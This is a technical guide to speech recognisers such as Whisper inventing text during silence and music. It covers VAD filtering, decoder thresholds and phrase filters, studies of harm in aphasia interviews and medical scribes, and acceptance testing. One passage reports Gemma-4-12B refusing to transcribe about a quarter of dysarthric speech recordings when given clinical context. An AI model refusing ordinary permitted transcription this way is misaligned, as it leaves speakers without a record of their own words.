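Segments that contain both speech and music need a separate test, because an empty transcript would be wrong for them. If a presenter says goodbye and music plays for the next fifteen seconds, the model should transcribe the goodbye and then stop. Calm-Whisper's training data has no examples of this, because every target transcript is empty. Raising the no-speech probability through projection can't separate the speech from the music, because that probability applies to the whole segment. If it passes the threshold, Whisper discards the goodbye along with any invented subtitle credit, and if it doesn't, the credit can stay. To test for both errors, a developer can add closing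 music to recordings that the model transcribes correctly, then count any text after the last spoken word and any speech that goes missing.

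## Filtering audio and text at run time

If closing music follows a presenter's goodbye, a separate program can cut the recording where the goodbye ends, so Whisper never receives the music. If some music still gets through, the developer can stop the decoder from writing certain tokens, discard text with poor scores, or delete stock phrases from the finished transcript. None of these filters requires training, though a hosted service may not offer all of them.

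### Removing non-speech audio before transcription

A voice activity detector (VAD) divides a recording into frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, and estimates whether each one contains speech. The program then joins neighbouring speech frames into regions and sends only those regions to the speech recogniser. When forming the regions, it bridges short gaps so that a breath doesn't split a sentence, drops regions too short to be a word, and usually pads both ends of each remaining region slightly.

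If a program cuts non-speech audio before recognition, the recogniser can't write text for it, whatever it learned from captions. But the program has to keep track of what it cut, or the timestamps will be wrong. If it removes 40 seconds of music starting at 1:00, a sentence at 1:05 in the shortened audio belongs at 1:45 in the original.

Cutting can also create silence, because Whisper's software pads a short region to fill the 30-second window. Packing several regions into one window avoids most of this padding, but it can join sentences that were minutes apart, and the decoder may treat them as continuous speech.

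Two free detectors are in common use. WebRTC VAD, part of the software that browsers use for calls, compares the energy in a few frequency bands with simple statistical models of speech and noise. Silero VAD is a small neural network. Either can mistake singing, laughter or a television in the next room for someone talking, and Wang and colleagues argue that no VAD can remove every non-speech segment.

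Some services include a VAD but leave it off by default. For example, Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, a hosted version of Whisper, has a VAD filter that users have to turn on.

### Blocking brackets and music symbols

A program can set the probability of some tokens to zero before the decoder chooses, and the remaining probabilities then grow in proportion:

new probability = old probability ÷ (1 − total probability of the blocked tokens)

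The default list in the code that OpenAI (2022) released with Whisper blocks brackets, musical notes, hash marks and asterisks to keep speaker names and sound labels out of transcripts. It allows commas, full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. According to the documentation of Whisper's *decoding options*, the value −1 selects this list.

Blocking a label doesn't make an empty transcript the most probable output. In the earlier example of closing music, the probabilities change as follows.

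| Output for closing music | Without the block | With [Music] blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "thanks for watching" | 54% | 69% |
| [Music] | 22% | 0% |
| Empty | 13% | 17% |
| Something else | 11% | 14% |

A decoder that always takes the most probable token would write the sign-off in both cases. Blocking the label matters more for a theme tune where the label is the most probable output. Suppose [Music] has a probability of 50%, "thanks for watching" 30% and an empty transcript 20%. With the label blocked, the sign-off rises to 60% and becomes the output. The block has then replaced a label that a later program could easily have deleted with a sentence that looks like speech.

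This is a prediction from invented numbers. A developer could test it by running the same non-speech clips with the block on and off, changing nothing else, and counting the labels, boilerplate and empty outputs.

The closest thing to such a test is a report in a GitHub thread, *option --suppress_token to reduce hallucinations / output special noise descriptions*. A user running Whisper medium on English audio set the program to block only the token for the timestamp 0.00. This setting replaces the default list of blocked tokens, so it also unblocked the brackets and music symbols. The user reported that most of the invented text for non-speech clips disappeared and that Whisper gave reasonable descriptions of the noise or music instead.

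That matches the prediction, but the user had changed two things at once and gave no counts. The same user later recommended an empty list, which changes only the block, but added that this didn't work with Whisper turbo. So the effect may exist in some versions of the model but not others.

Where it does work, a developer could let the model write labels and then delete any bracketed text except language notes, which need a flag instead. Unblocking the whole list also gave another user in the thread stray hyphens at the start of some lines, so that user planned to unblock only the tokens that introduce descriptions of noise.

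Blocking can also cause errors in transcripts of ordinary speech. OpenAI's first list included single quotes and hyphens, which correct transcripts often need. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, copied both into its Whisper settings, and sanchit-gandhi later removed them in *Allow single quotes "'" and hyphens "-*. The @ sign is still on OpenAI's list, so Whisper can't write a spoken email address in the usual form.

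### Whisper's score thresholds

After decoding a window, Whisper's transcription program checks three scores.

| Score | Default limit | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Above 2.4 | The program decodes the window again |
| Average log probability | Below −1.0 | The program decodes the window again |
| No-speech probability | Above 0.6 | The program discards the window, but only if the average log probability is also below −1.0 |

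The average log probability measures how confident the decoder was in its text. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Text that the model has seen thousands of times usually scores much higher. Suppose Whisper gives silence a no-speech probability of 0.9 but writes a subtitle credit in which every token has a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is −0.22, so the program keeps the credit despite the high no-speech probability.

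When the no-speech probability is low and the text is uncertain, the program decodes the window again at a higher temperature. The temperature starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.2 until the text passes both the compression and log-probability checks or the temperature reaches 1. If every attempt fails, the program keeps the last one, so the compression check never deletes text by itself.

When the program discards a window, it skips all of it, so a whispered sentence in the middle of thirty seconds of traffic noise would be lost along with any invented text.

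OpenAI has changed how the checks interact. In the first release, the program finished all its retries before checking for silence, so a random retry could produce text with a high enough average log probability to keep a window that would otherwise have been discarded. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* stopped the retries once the no-speech probability was high enough. But it also stopped retries for repetitive loops, which the silence check then kept because their average log probability was high. OpenAI's *Bugfix* restricted the shortcut to text with a low average log probability. Two products built on different versions of the code can therefore give different transcripts with the same thresholds.

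A developer can switch off the log-probability condition and filter on the no-speech probability alone. How much this helps depends on the model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that, with this rule, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced large-v3's average hallucination rate on three sound collections only from 47.23% to 45.99%. Many of the clips must therefore have had a no-speech probability below 0.5. For Whisper small, Borodin and colleagues found a threshold that removed nearly all the hallucinations. OpenAI's default of 0.6 comes from trials on a few datasets, so there is no reason to expect it to suit every model and recording.

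The compression ratio detects loops:

compression ratio = length of the text ÷ length of the text after compression

Compression software shortens repeated text by storing it once and noting where it recurs. "Thanks for watching" has 19 characters but takes up 27 bytes after compression, because the compressed file needs some extra bytes, so its ratio is about 0.7. Three repetitions have a ratio of about 2.0 and pass. Four repetitions have 79 characters and compress to about 30 bytes, a ratio of 2.6, which is over the limit. A single sign-off or credit always passes this check.

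OpenAI's first release measured text in characters before compression and in bytes afterwards. Because an Arabic letter takes two bytes, a loop of the Arabic translator's credit would have had a lower ratio than a similar loop in English, and might have got past the filter.

Users of OpenAI's hosted service can inspect the same scores. In one example from its documentation, a spoken sentence about a beach has a no-speech probability of 0.01, an average log probability of −0.29 and a compression ratio of 1.24. According to OpenAI's *Create transcription*, setting the temperature to zero lets the service raise it automatically, so retries stay enabled. Passing a single temperature of zero to the 2022 Python code turns them off.

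### Using earlier text as context

By default, Whisper's program gives the decoder the text it produced for earlier windows. This helps with names and with sentences that run from one window into the next, but it can also carry errors forward. *Whisper hallucination*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the Whisper paper's warning that a bad transcript in one window may harm the next.

Text from a window discarded as silent doesn't become context for later windows, but an invented credit that passes the checks does. The decoder may then repeat that credit or add another. The program resets the context only after a window whose final temperature was above 0.5. If the decoder assigns a high probability to its invented text, the temperature stays at zero and the text remains in the context.

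Later versions of the code let the developer turn the context off. This can stop an invented phrase from spreading, but it doesn't prevent the model from inventing one. Without the context, names may also change spelling from one window to the next.

Popular AI (2026), in *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it*, suggests a quick way to distinguish invented text from repetition caused by context. The developer cuts out a 30 to 60 second clip with speech on both sides of the invented text, then transcribes it with the context on and off. If turning the context off removes the long repetition but not the first invention, the context caused the repetition. Running the clip again with a VAD shows whether removing the non-speech audio also removes the remaining invention. Popular AI also describes a user's report from September 2026 that Whisper turbo repeated Chinese phrases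 while a microphone had failed, then transcribed normally once the sound returned. The problem therefore still affects users of a recent version of the model.

### Deleting phrases from the transcript

The last filter works on text alone. Barański and colleagues listed phrases that Whisper often wrote in their large test of non-speech audio. Their filter collapses loops and then deletes any listed phrase from the transcript. They left "thank you" off the list because people often say it, so the filter can't remove the most common invented phrase, which made up about a quarter of Whisper's output in that test.

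Results from a shorter list show how much the filter's effect depends on the choice of phrases. The projection paper took 11 phrases from Whisper's output on part of ESC-50, including "thank you", "i'm sorry", "the end" and "bf watch tv 2021", and deleted exact matches from Whisper's transcripts of other clips. Large-v3's hallucination rate fell from 44.25% to 38.75% on the remaining ESC-50 clips and from 21.35% to 18.11% on FSD50K, but only from 76.08% to 75.41% on UrbanSound8K. The list didn't include "so", the most common output for UrbanSound8K clips in Wang and colleagues' test.

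Adding "so" would improve that result but harm transcripts of speech. A filter that deletes listed phrases wherever they occur would turn "so we left" into "we left" and "thanks for watching the children" into "the children". It is safer to delete a phrase only when it makes up a whole caption line. That still removes a spoken "thank you" that stands alone, so for ordinary phrases the developer should also require that the VAD found no speech at that time. Whisper's timestamps can be inaccurate, so the check should allow a second or two on either side.

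The list has to cover every language the system writes in, because the Arabic and German credits that Healy collected wouldn't match an English list or a translation of one. A developer who supports Arabic needs phrases from Arabic output and someone who can tell which of them people also say aloud.

### How much each filter helps

Barański and colleagues compared VADs and text filters on the version of their recordings in which the added sounds don't overlap the speech. Whisper had transcribed the speech correctly without the added sounds, so any errors must come from the sounds or the filters.

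| Filter | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 8.0% |
| Loop and phrase removal | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD, then loop and phrase removal | 6.5% |

Silero did far better than WebRTC VAD, probably because it removed most of the added sounds while WebRTC VAD let many through. The most important choice when adding a VAD is therefore which one to use. The remaining 8.0% could include speech that Silero cut as well as text that Whisper invented.

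Removing loops and phrases also helped a great deal, but the deleted phrases may account for only a small part of the improvement, because collapsing a long loop lowers the word error rate far more than deleting a single "thanks for watching". The filter would therefore help less on recordings where Whisper is less likely to loop. The untreated error rate of 104.8% may also be higher than a user would get by default, since Barański and colleagues fixed the temperature at zero and apparently had no retries to break the loops.

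They also report that 0.0% of files have detected inventions after phrase removal. This figure doesn't measure how well the filter works, because the filter removes exactly the loops and listed phrases that they counted as inventions. The word error rate is more informative because it also includes invented sentences that aren't on the list.

The projection paper tested WhisperX, a program that runs a VAD before Whisper, on clips without speech. Large-v3's average hallucination rate on the three sound collections fell from 47.23% to 5.24%. WhisperX also rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings, which is encouraging, but those are audiobook recordings by people speaking clearly and close to a microphone. It might still reject mumbled answers.

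WhisperX also had a lower word error rate than ordinary Whisper on the clearer LibriSpeech recordings (2.67% versus 4.07%). Those recordings contain few long gaps for a VAD to remove, so the difference could come from how WhisperX divides and decodes audio.

### A VAD and Whisper on 180 noise clips

Wang and colleagues cite a much less favourable result for a VAD, in which version 5 of Silero was right on only 61% of the clips in ESC-50. None of those clips should contain speech, so Silero must have detected speech in the other 39%.

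Suppose a developer has 180 clips like those in ESC-50. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 44.25% of such clips in the projection paper's test, or about 80 of the 180. If the developer adds a VAD that passes 39% of them, Whisper receives about 70 clips. If the two programs make their mistakes independently, the expected number of inventions is

180 × 0.39 × 0.4425 ≈ 31

so the VAD removes about 49 inventions and leaves 31. A phrase list as effective as the one in the projection paper would reduce those to about 27.

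The VAD's mistakes and Whisper's may well not be independent. Whisper wrote "i'm the best" for a rooster in ESC-50, and a VAD might also mistake the crowing for speech. Whisper could invent text for anywhere from none to all 70 of the clips that the VAD wrongly passes. The developer can find out how many only by running both programs on the same clips.

At the measured WhisperX rate of 5.24%, 180 clips would produce about nine invented captions. That rate is an average over three collections, so the rate for ESC-50 could be higher. The paper cites both WhisperX and Silero when it describes its VAD, so it is unclear whether WhisperX ran Silero in that test. A better detector or a different threshold could explain the gap between nine and 31.

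The 61% may also be consistent with Silero's good result on speech with added sounds. Accuracy for whole clips probably counts any detected speech as a failure, even if the VAD removes most of the clip, while word error rate depends on how much text Whisper writes for the audio that remains. If Silero passes one second of a 30-second noise clip, it fails on that clip but still removes 29 seconds of audio that could have led to a loop.

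### Setting thresholds without losing quiet speech

A stricter VAD removes more noise but also more speech. The lost speech is likely to come from people who speak softly, sit far from the microphone or answer in one word. Readers often spot an invented subtitle credit, but they can't tell when a "no" is missing after a nurse's question. Before changing any setting, a developer should make sure the test clips from the system's own recordings include plenty of quiet speech.

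The table gives invented results for a VAD tested on 300 stretches of audio with speech, many of them quiet, and 300 without. At a higher threshold, the VAD needs stronger evidence of speech. The last two columns apply the results to a service where 900 of every 1,000 stretches contain speech, if Whisper writes text for 44.25% of the noise that the VAD lets through.

| VAD threshold | Speech lost, of 300 | Noise passed, of 300 | Speech lost per 1,000 | Inventions per 1,000 |
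|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 126 | 6 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 84 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 prevents 12 invented captions but loses 57 more stretches of speech. The low threshold makes the fewest errors here because most of the audio contains speech. Based on the same test results, the high threshold could be better for a camera that records an empty street all night.

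The developer should then check the chosen threshold on recordings that were not used to choose it. Even if none of 300 new stretches of speech is lost, the 95% Wilson interval for the true loss rate extends up to 1.3%.

Counting whole stretches of lost speech misses smaller losses, such as the first syllable of a sentence. The developer can find these by transcribing the same recordings with and without the VAD, marking every word that appears only without it, and listening to the audio at those points. Some of the marked words will be inventions that the VAD prevented, and the rest will be speech it cut. Increasing the padding around each region may save the first syllable without lowering the threshold.

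Whisper's own thresholds need retesting once the VAD is in place. The VAD has already removed most of the silence, so a larger share of the windows that the no-speech check rejects will contain real speech. Some users of large-v2 have found that the score checks dropped correct Chinese and Japanese text. A developer who sees this could loosen the no-speech check and rely more on the VAD, if the hallucination rate on the non-speech clips stays acceptable.

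The system can keep uncertain segments instead of deleting them. The projection paper suggests transcribing them again or having a person review them. For example, if the VAD finds no speech but Whisper writes "thank you" with high confidence, the program could leave the line out of the transcript and save the text with its audio. A reviewer could then restore the line if someone did say it.

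## Deciding whether a system is fit for a given use

Whether a model should write "(applause)" when an audience claps depends on who will use the output. A deaf viewer of a televised concert needs the label. A clerk preparing the transcript of a public hearing may have to delete it, and a live translation system with a synthetic voice would say "applause" as though the speaker had said it. Before testing a system, a developer or buyer therefore has to decide what it should output when nobody is speaking.

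| Use | Output needed when nobody speaks | "(applause)" over clapping | "(applause)" over static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for deaf viewers | A description of any sound that matters | Correct | Wrong |
| Court transcript | Nothing, or a marked gap | Wrong, unless the court's format includes such notes | Wrong |
| Medical transcript | Nothing, or a marked gap | Wrong | Wrong |
| Live translation | Nothing | Wrong | Wrong |

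If captions go blank while an audience claps, a deaf viewer misses the applause, so a captioning service has to count missed sounds as well as false labels. The hallucination rate is the wrong measure for captioning because it can count a correct "(applause)" as invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* treats an empty transcript as the only correct answer for non-speech audio, which suits the other three uses but not captioning.

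In a court or clinic, an unmarked gap in a transcript can hide something the reader needs. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness whether he signed a contract, and the recording then has twelve seconds without clear speech. If the transcript goes straight to the next question, the reader can't tell that the witness had time to answer, or that he may have mumbled something the model missed. A mark such as "[no speech detected, 12 seconds]" allows for both possibilities. The program that formats the transcript can add the mark from the timestamps, so nobody has to train the model to write it.

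### Invented text in interviews with people who have aphasia

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of harm from invented text. The team used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group who don't. The 437 people in the sample described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long. They sent the clips to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May, with the language set to English and all other settings left at their defaults.

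Koenecke and colleagues noticed that invented text often changed from one run to the next. They therefore searched for clips where the April and May transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked these by hand. In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got this nearly right both times, but in April it added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

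The paper reports invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text, which matches the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary.

| | People with aphasia | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Clips with invented text, April or May 2023 | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) |
| Average share of a clip without a voice | 41% | 15% |
| Of those clips, still with invented text in December 2023 | 9 of 92 | 3 of 95 |

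The difference between speakers with aphasia and controls is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). It remained when the team compared clips from speakers matched for age, gender, race and education, with rates of 1.82% for speakers with aphasia and 1.16% for controls.

Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses explain the gap, since people with aphasia pause more. Their data support this only in part. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with invented text had no voice for 42.4% of their length on average, compared with 40.6% for the other clips. For controls, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. The team also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an invention. The coefficient for the share of a clip without a voice was 0.951, so going from the controls' average to that of the speakers with aphasia multiplies the odds by

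e^(0.951 × (0.41 − 0.15)) ≈ 1.28

This increase is modest, and the standard error of 0.438 makes its size uncertain. Pauses don't seem to be the whole cause. When the team also matched clips for speaking speed and the share of each clip without a voice, transcripts for speakers with aphasia still contained invented text more often. The paper reports rates of 0.02% with aphasia and 0.006% without, but either would be less than one of the 2,352 clips compared. The figures are probably proportions, meaning 2% and 0.6%.

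A rate of 1% per sentence adds up over a long recording. *Psychotic Whisper*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calculates that an interview of 100 sentences would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no invented text. For speakers with aphasia, the post gets 15%, but it appears to have used the p-value of 0.019 as the rate. The correct rate of 1.7% gives 18%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in noisy recordings, more interviews will have none and the rest will have several each.

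### How much of the invented text came from captions

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 faulty transcripts as harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained what they call false authority. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one of the violent transcripts, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added a rambling passage in which someone "killed a number of people".

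"Harmful" here means that the text could do harm if someone believed it. The team judged the wording and did not look for people it had harmed. The category is broad and includes "That's my daughter", which Whisper added to a story about a father rescuing a cat. That sentence could matter a lot in a custody case, but in most transcripts it would only confuse the reader.

Caption boilerplate would fall mostly under false authority, a category that covers the language of YouTubers and newscasters, thanks to viewers, and links to websites. In one clip, Whisper followed an unfinished sentence about Cinderella with "Thank you for watching!" But this category makes up only 8% of the 312 transcripts, which is about 25, or roughly one in every 1,000 that the team collected. Some of those, such as an invitation to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency, may not come from captions. None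 of the published examples is a sound label.

The true number of caption phrases could be higher, because the search only found clips whose two transcripts differed. It would have missed a clip where Whisper wrote the same "thanks for watching" both times, and stock phrases are more likely than a rambling story to come out the same twice. The clips were also single sentences, with little of the closing music or long silence that leads Whisper to write credits. Barański and colleagues got invented text far more often, but they used files without speech, so the two rates can't be compared.

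Koenecke and colleagues link the YouTube phrases to press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. But those reports describe Whisper's output being used to train another model, not Whisper being trained on YouTube captions. The phrases themselves are better evidence that Whisper learned them from captions. The study is good evidence that invented text can appear in ordinary interviews and seriously misrepresent the speaker, but it provides little evidence of how often caption labels do so.

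### Later tests of the same recordings

When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They credit an update to Whisper in late November. Chance can't explain such a large drop, because the totals imply that 125 of the clips had failed in both April and May. We would still expect some improvement by chance, since the clips were chosen because Whisper had failed on them.

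It is less clear whether the rate fell for the whole collection. The team found one new invention in a random sample of 250 clips. The 95% interval is 0.07% to 2.2%, which includes the original rate of 1.4%.

Six other services, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, produced no comparable inventions on the 187 clips. The team concluded that the problem was "an OpenAI-specific concern" at the time. The comparison favours the other services, because the set included only clips on which Whisper had failed. The conclusion also doesn't describe speech recognisers today, since every model in the 2026 tests for *HALAS* invented text. On average, a model's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions.

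*CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested the same clips with a model based on Whisper that aims for word-for-word transcripts and accurate timing. The model produced no harmful inventions but looped on 10 recordings. Its developers remove such loops by deleting any token that lasts less than 50 milliseconds, which is too short for almost any spoken word. The method depends on accurate timestamps, so it may work less well with ordinary Whisper.

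### Cases from health care, courts and broadcasting

People have rarely traced a damaging transcript to a silent stretch of a recording. The clearest examples so far come from tests and individual users. For example, Chirp 2 repeated phrases over television music, and Whisper turbo wrote Chinese phrases while a microphone wasn't working. In both cases, we know what the audio contained when the text appeared, but neither involved an official record.

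Developers told reporters that invented text tended to appear during pauses, background sounds or music, according to an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2024). More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, according to the same article. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

The most detailed official findings come from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which examined how the province chose AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write a medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations. Of the 20 suppliers it approved, nine had systems that fabricated information. Some notes contained recommendations for blood tests or therapy that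 nobody had mentioned, and others contained the statement "no masses found". Twelve systems recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

The audit did not trace these errors to particular moments in the audio, so we can't use them to estimate how often silence leads to invented text. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a scribe first turns the audio into a transcript and then turns the transcript into a note. A blood test that nobody ordered could come from either stage, although it seems more typical of the second stage filling in a standard treatment plan than of the first responding to noise.

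Other studies of scribes have the same limitation. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings. The 47% is a share of staff, so it doesn't show how many notes were wrong. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that all six products it tested left out background noise that wasn't conversation. The note-writing stage may help, since it would probably discard a stray "thanks for watching", but it might keep an invented "no" after a question about chest pain.

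Social workers in Britain also use these tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute found them in 85 local authorities, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records but does not say what caused them. Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), written for the institute, says the tools could save social workers a lot of time but need regulation, testing and guidance.

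Two American courts complained about transcripts in 2026. A Virginia judge refused to release a machine transcript of a custody trial because it was "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*, 2026). Indiana appeal judges found a transcript that attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court, but they only inferred from the errors that AI may have helped to prepare it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). Neither court mentioned text appearing during silence, so these are cases of general transcription errors.

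### Testing before acceptance

A buyer should start with recordings from the place where the system will work. For a clinic, these would include typing, a crying child, the minutes when the doctor leaves the room, and patients who speak quietly or have a speech impairment. The number of clips needed depends on how low an error rate the buyer wants to confirm. Even if a system makes no errors, it takes 381 clips to bring the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval down to 1%. The buyer needs that many clips without speech to check for invented text, and another 381 with speech to check for missed speech.

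The buyer should also run the test itself rather than accept the supplier's results. In Ontario, suppliers processed the two recordings themselves and sent in the notes. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have run the recordings several times. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper's invented text changed between runs, so a supplier could get rid of an invented passage by running the recording again. A buyer who runs each clip several times and records every result would see such differences.

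The test should use the exact instructions the finished product gives the model. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave models clinical information about speakers with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to understand. With that information, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4% without it. It often treated a spoken command as a request to itself and declined it. Such a refusal omits the speaker's words and adds text that nobody said, so the buyer should count both errors.

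### Limits and costs for each kind of error

Invented text and lost speech need separate limits, because a buyer can't tell from the word error rate (WER) alone which problem to fix. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) tested Whisper large-v3 on Dutch speakers and found average WERs of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for controls. The highest error rates came from both long inventions and speech that Whisper had dropped as "no speech".

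The buyer should set both limits before the test and reject any system that exceeds either one. Supply Ontario did not set a minimum score for accuracy, which counted for only 20 of the 530 available points. A supplier needed 371 points for approval, so it could pass with a score of zero for accuracy.

If more than one system meets the limits, the buyer can compare the cost of their errors:

total cost = inventions × cost of an invention + losses × cost of a loss

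In the invented example below, two systems process 1,000 stretches of audio, of which 800 contain speech and 200 don't. System B has a stricter filter for non-speech audio.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches with invented text, of 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Stretches of lost speech, of 800 | 4 | 12 |
| Total cost if each error costs 1 | 24 | 14 |
| Total cost if an invention costs 1 and a loss costs 5 | 40 | 62 |

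System B is better if losing speech and inventing it are equally bad. This might be true for a searchable archive of interviews, where both errors mostly waste a researcher's time. In a clinic, losing an answer about an allergy could do far more harm than adding a stray "thanks for watching". If each loss there is treated as 5 times as bad as an invention, system A is better. The ranking reverses when a loss is 2.25 times as bad.

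The ranking can also reverse when only the share of speech changes. If 950 of the 1,000 stretches contain speech and the error rates stay the same, system A makes about 10 errors and system B about 15, so A is better even when both kinds of error are equally serious. With so few errors in the test, the buyer also needs to check how certain the ranking is. The 95% intervals for lost speech overlap, at 0.2% to 1.3% for system A and 0.9% to 2.6% for system B, so a larger test would be worthwhile before an expensive purchase.

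Giving every invented phrase the same penalty is a simplification. An invented drug allergy could be more dangerous than a missing "good morning", so a clinic may want to set separate penalties for errors in medical facts and errors in small talk.

### Checking the system in use

Even a system that passes will make some errors, and a reviewer needs the audio to find them. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a speech collection to see what words models would add. Whisper small added 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Qwen3-1.7B added 1,353, but most of these completed a sentence grammatically or replaced its content. Without the recording, a reader can spot a loop but will find a plausible ending to a sentence much harder to catch.

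The program should therefore mark uncertain segments and link each mark to the audio. Useful signs include text where the VAD found no speech, speech for which the recogniser wrote nothing, and a low score from the recogniser. The reviewer can then play a few seconds and correct the line. Some products make this impossible by deleting the recordings. Nabla's tool does this, according to a 2024 summary of others' findings by Bjarnason, a web developer. Keeping medical audio creates a privacy risk, so a clinic could store it securely and delete it once a doctor has approved the note.

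That approval should be a required step. Ontario's doctors were supposed to review the notes under their guidelines, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended that suppliers add this confirmation. Someone also needs to check a random sample of approved notes against the audio, because text the system invented with high confidence may be unmarked, and a busy doctor may approve it.

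The buyer should repeat the acceptance test after every update to the model, the VAD or the instructions. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that Ontario's results apply to tools available up to summer 2025 and that accuracy can change over time. Rerunning the old recordings shows what the update changed, and adding new ones shows whether the system does well only on familiar clips. The supplier of a hosted service may change the model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of updates. If the supplier won't agree, the buyer can run a small set of clips every week and repeat the full test whenever the results change.
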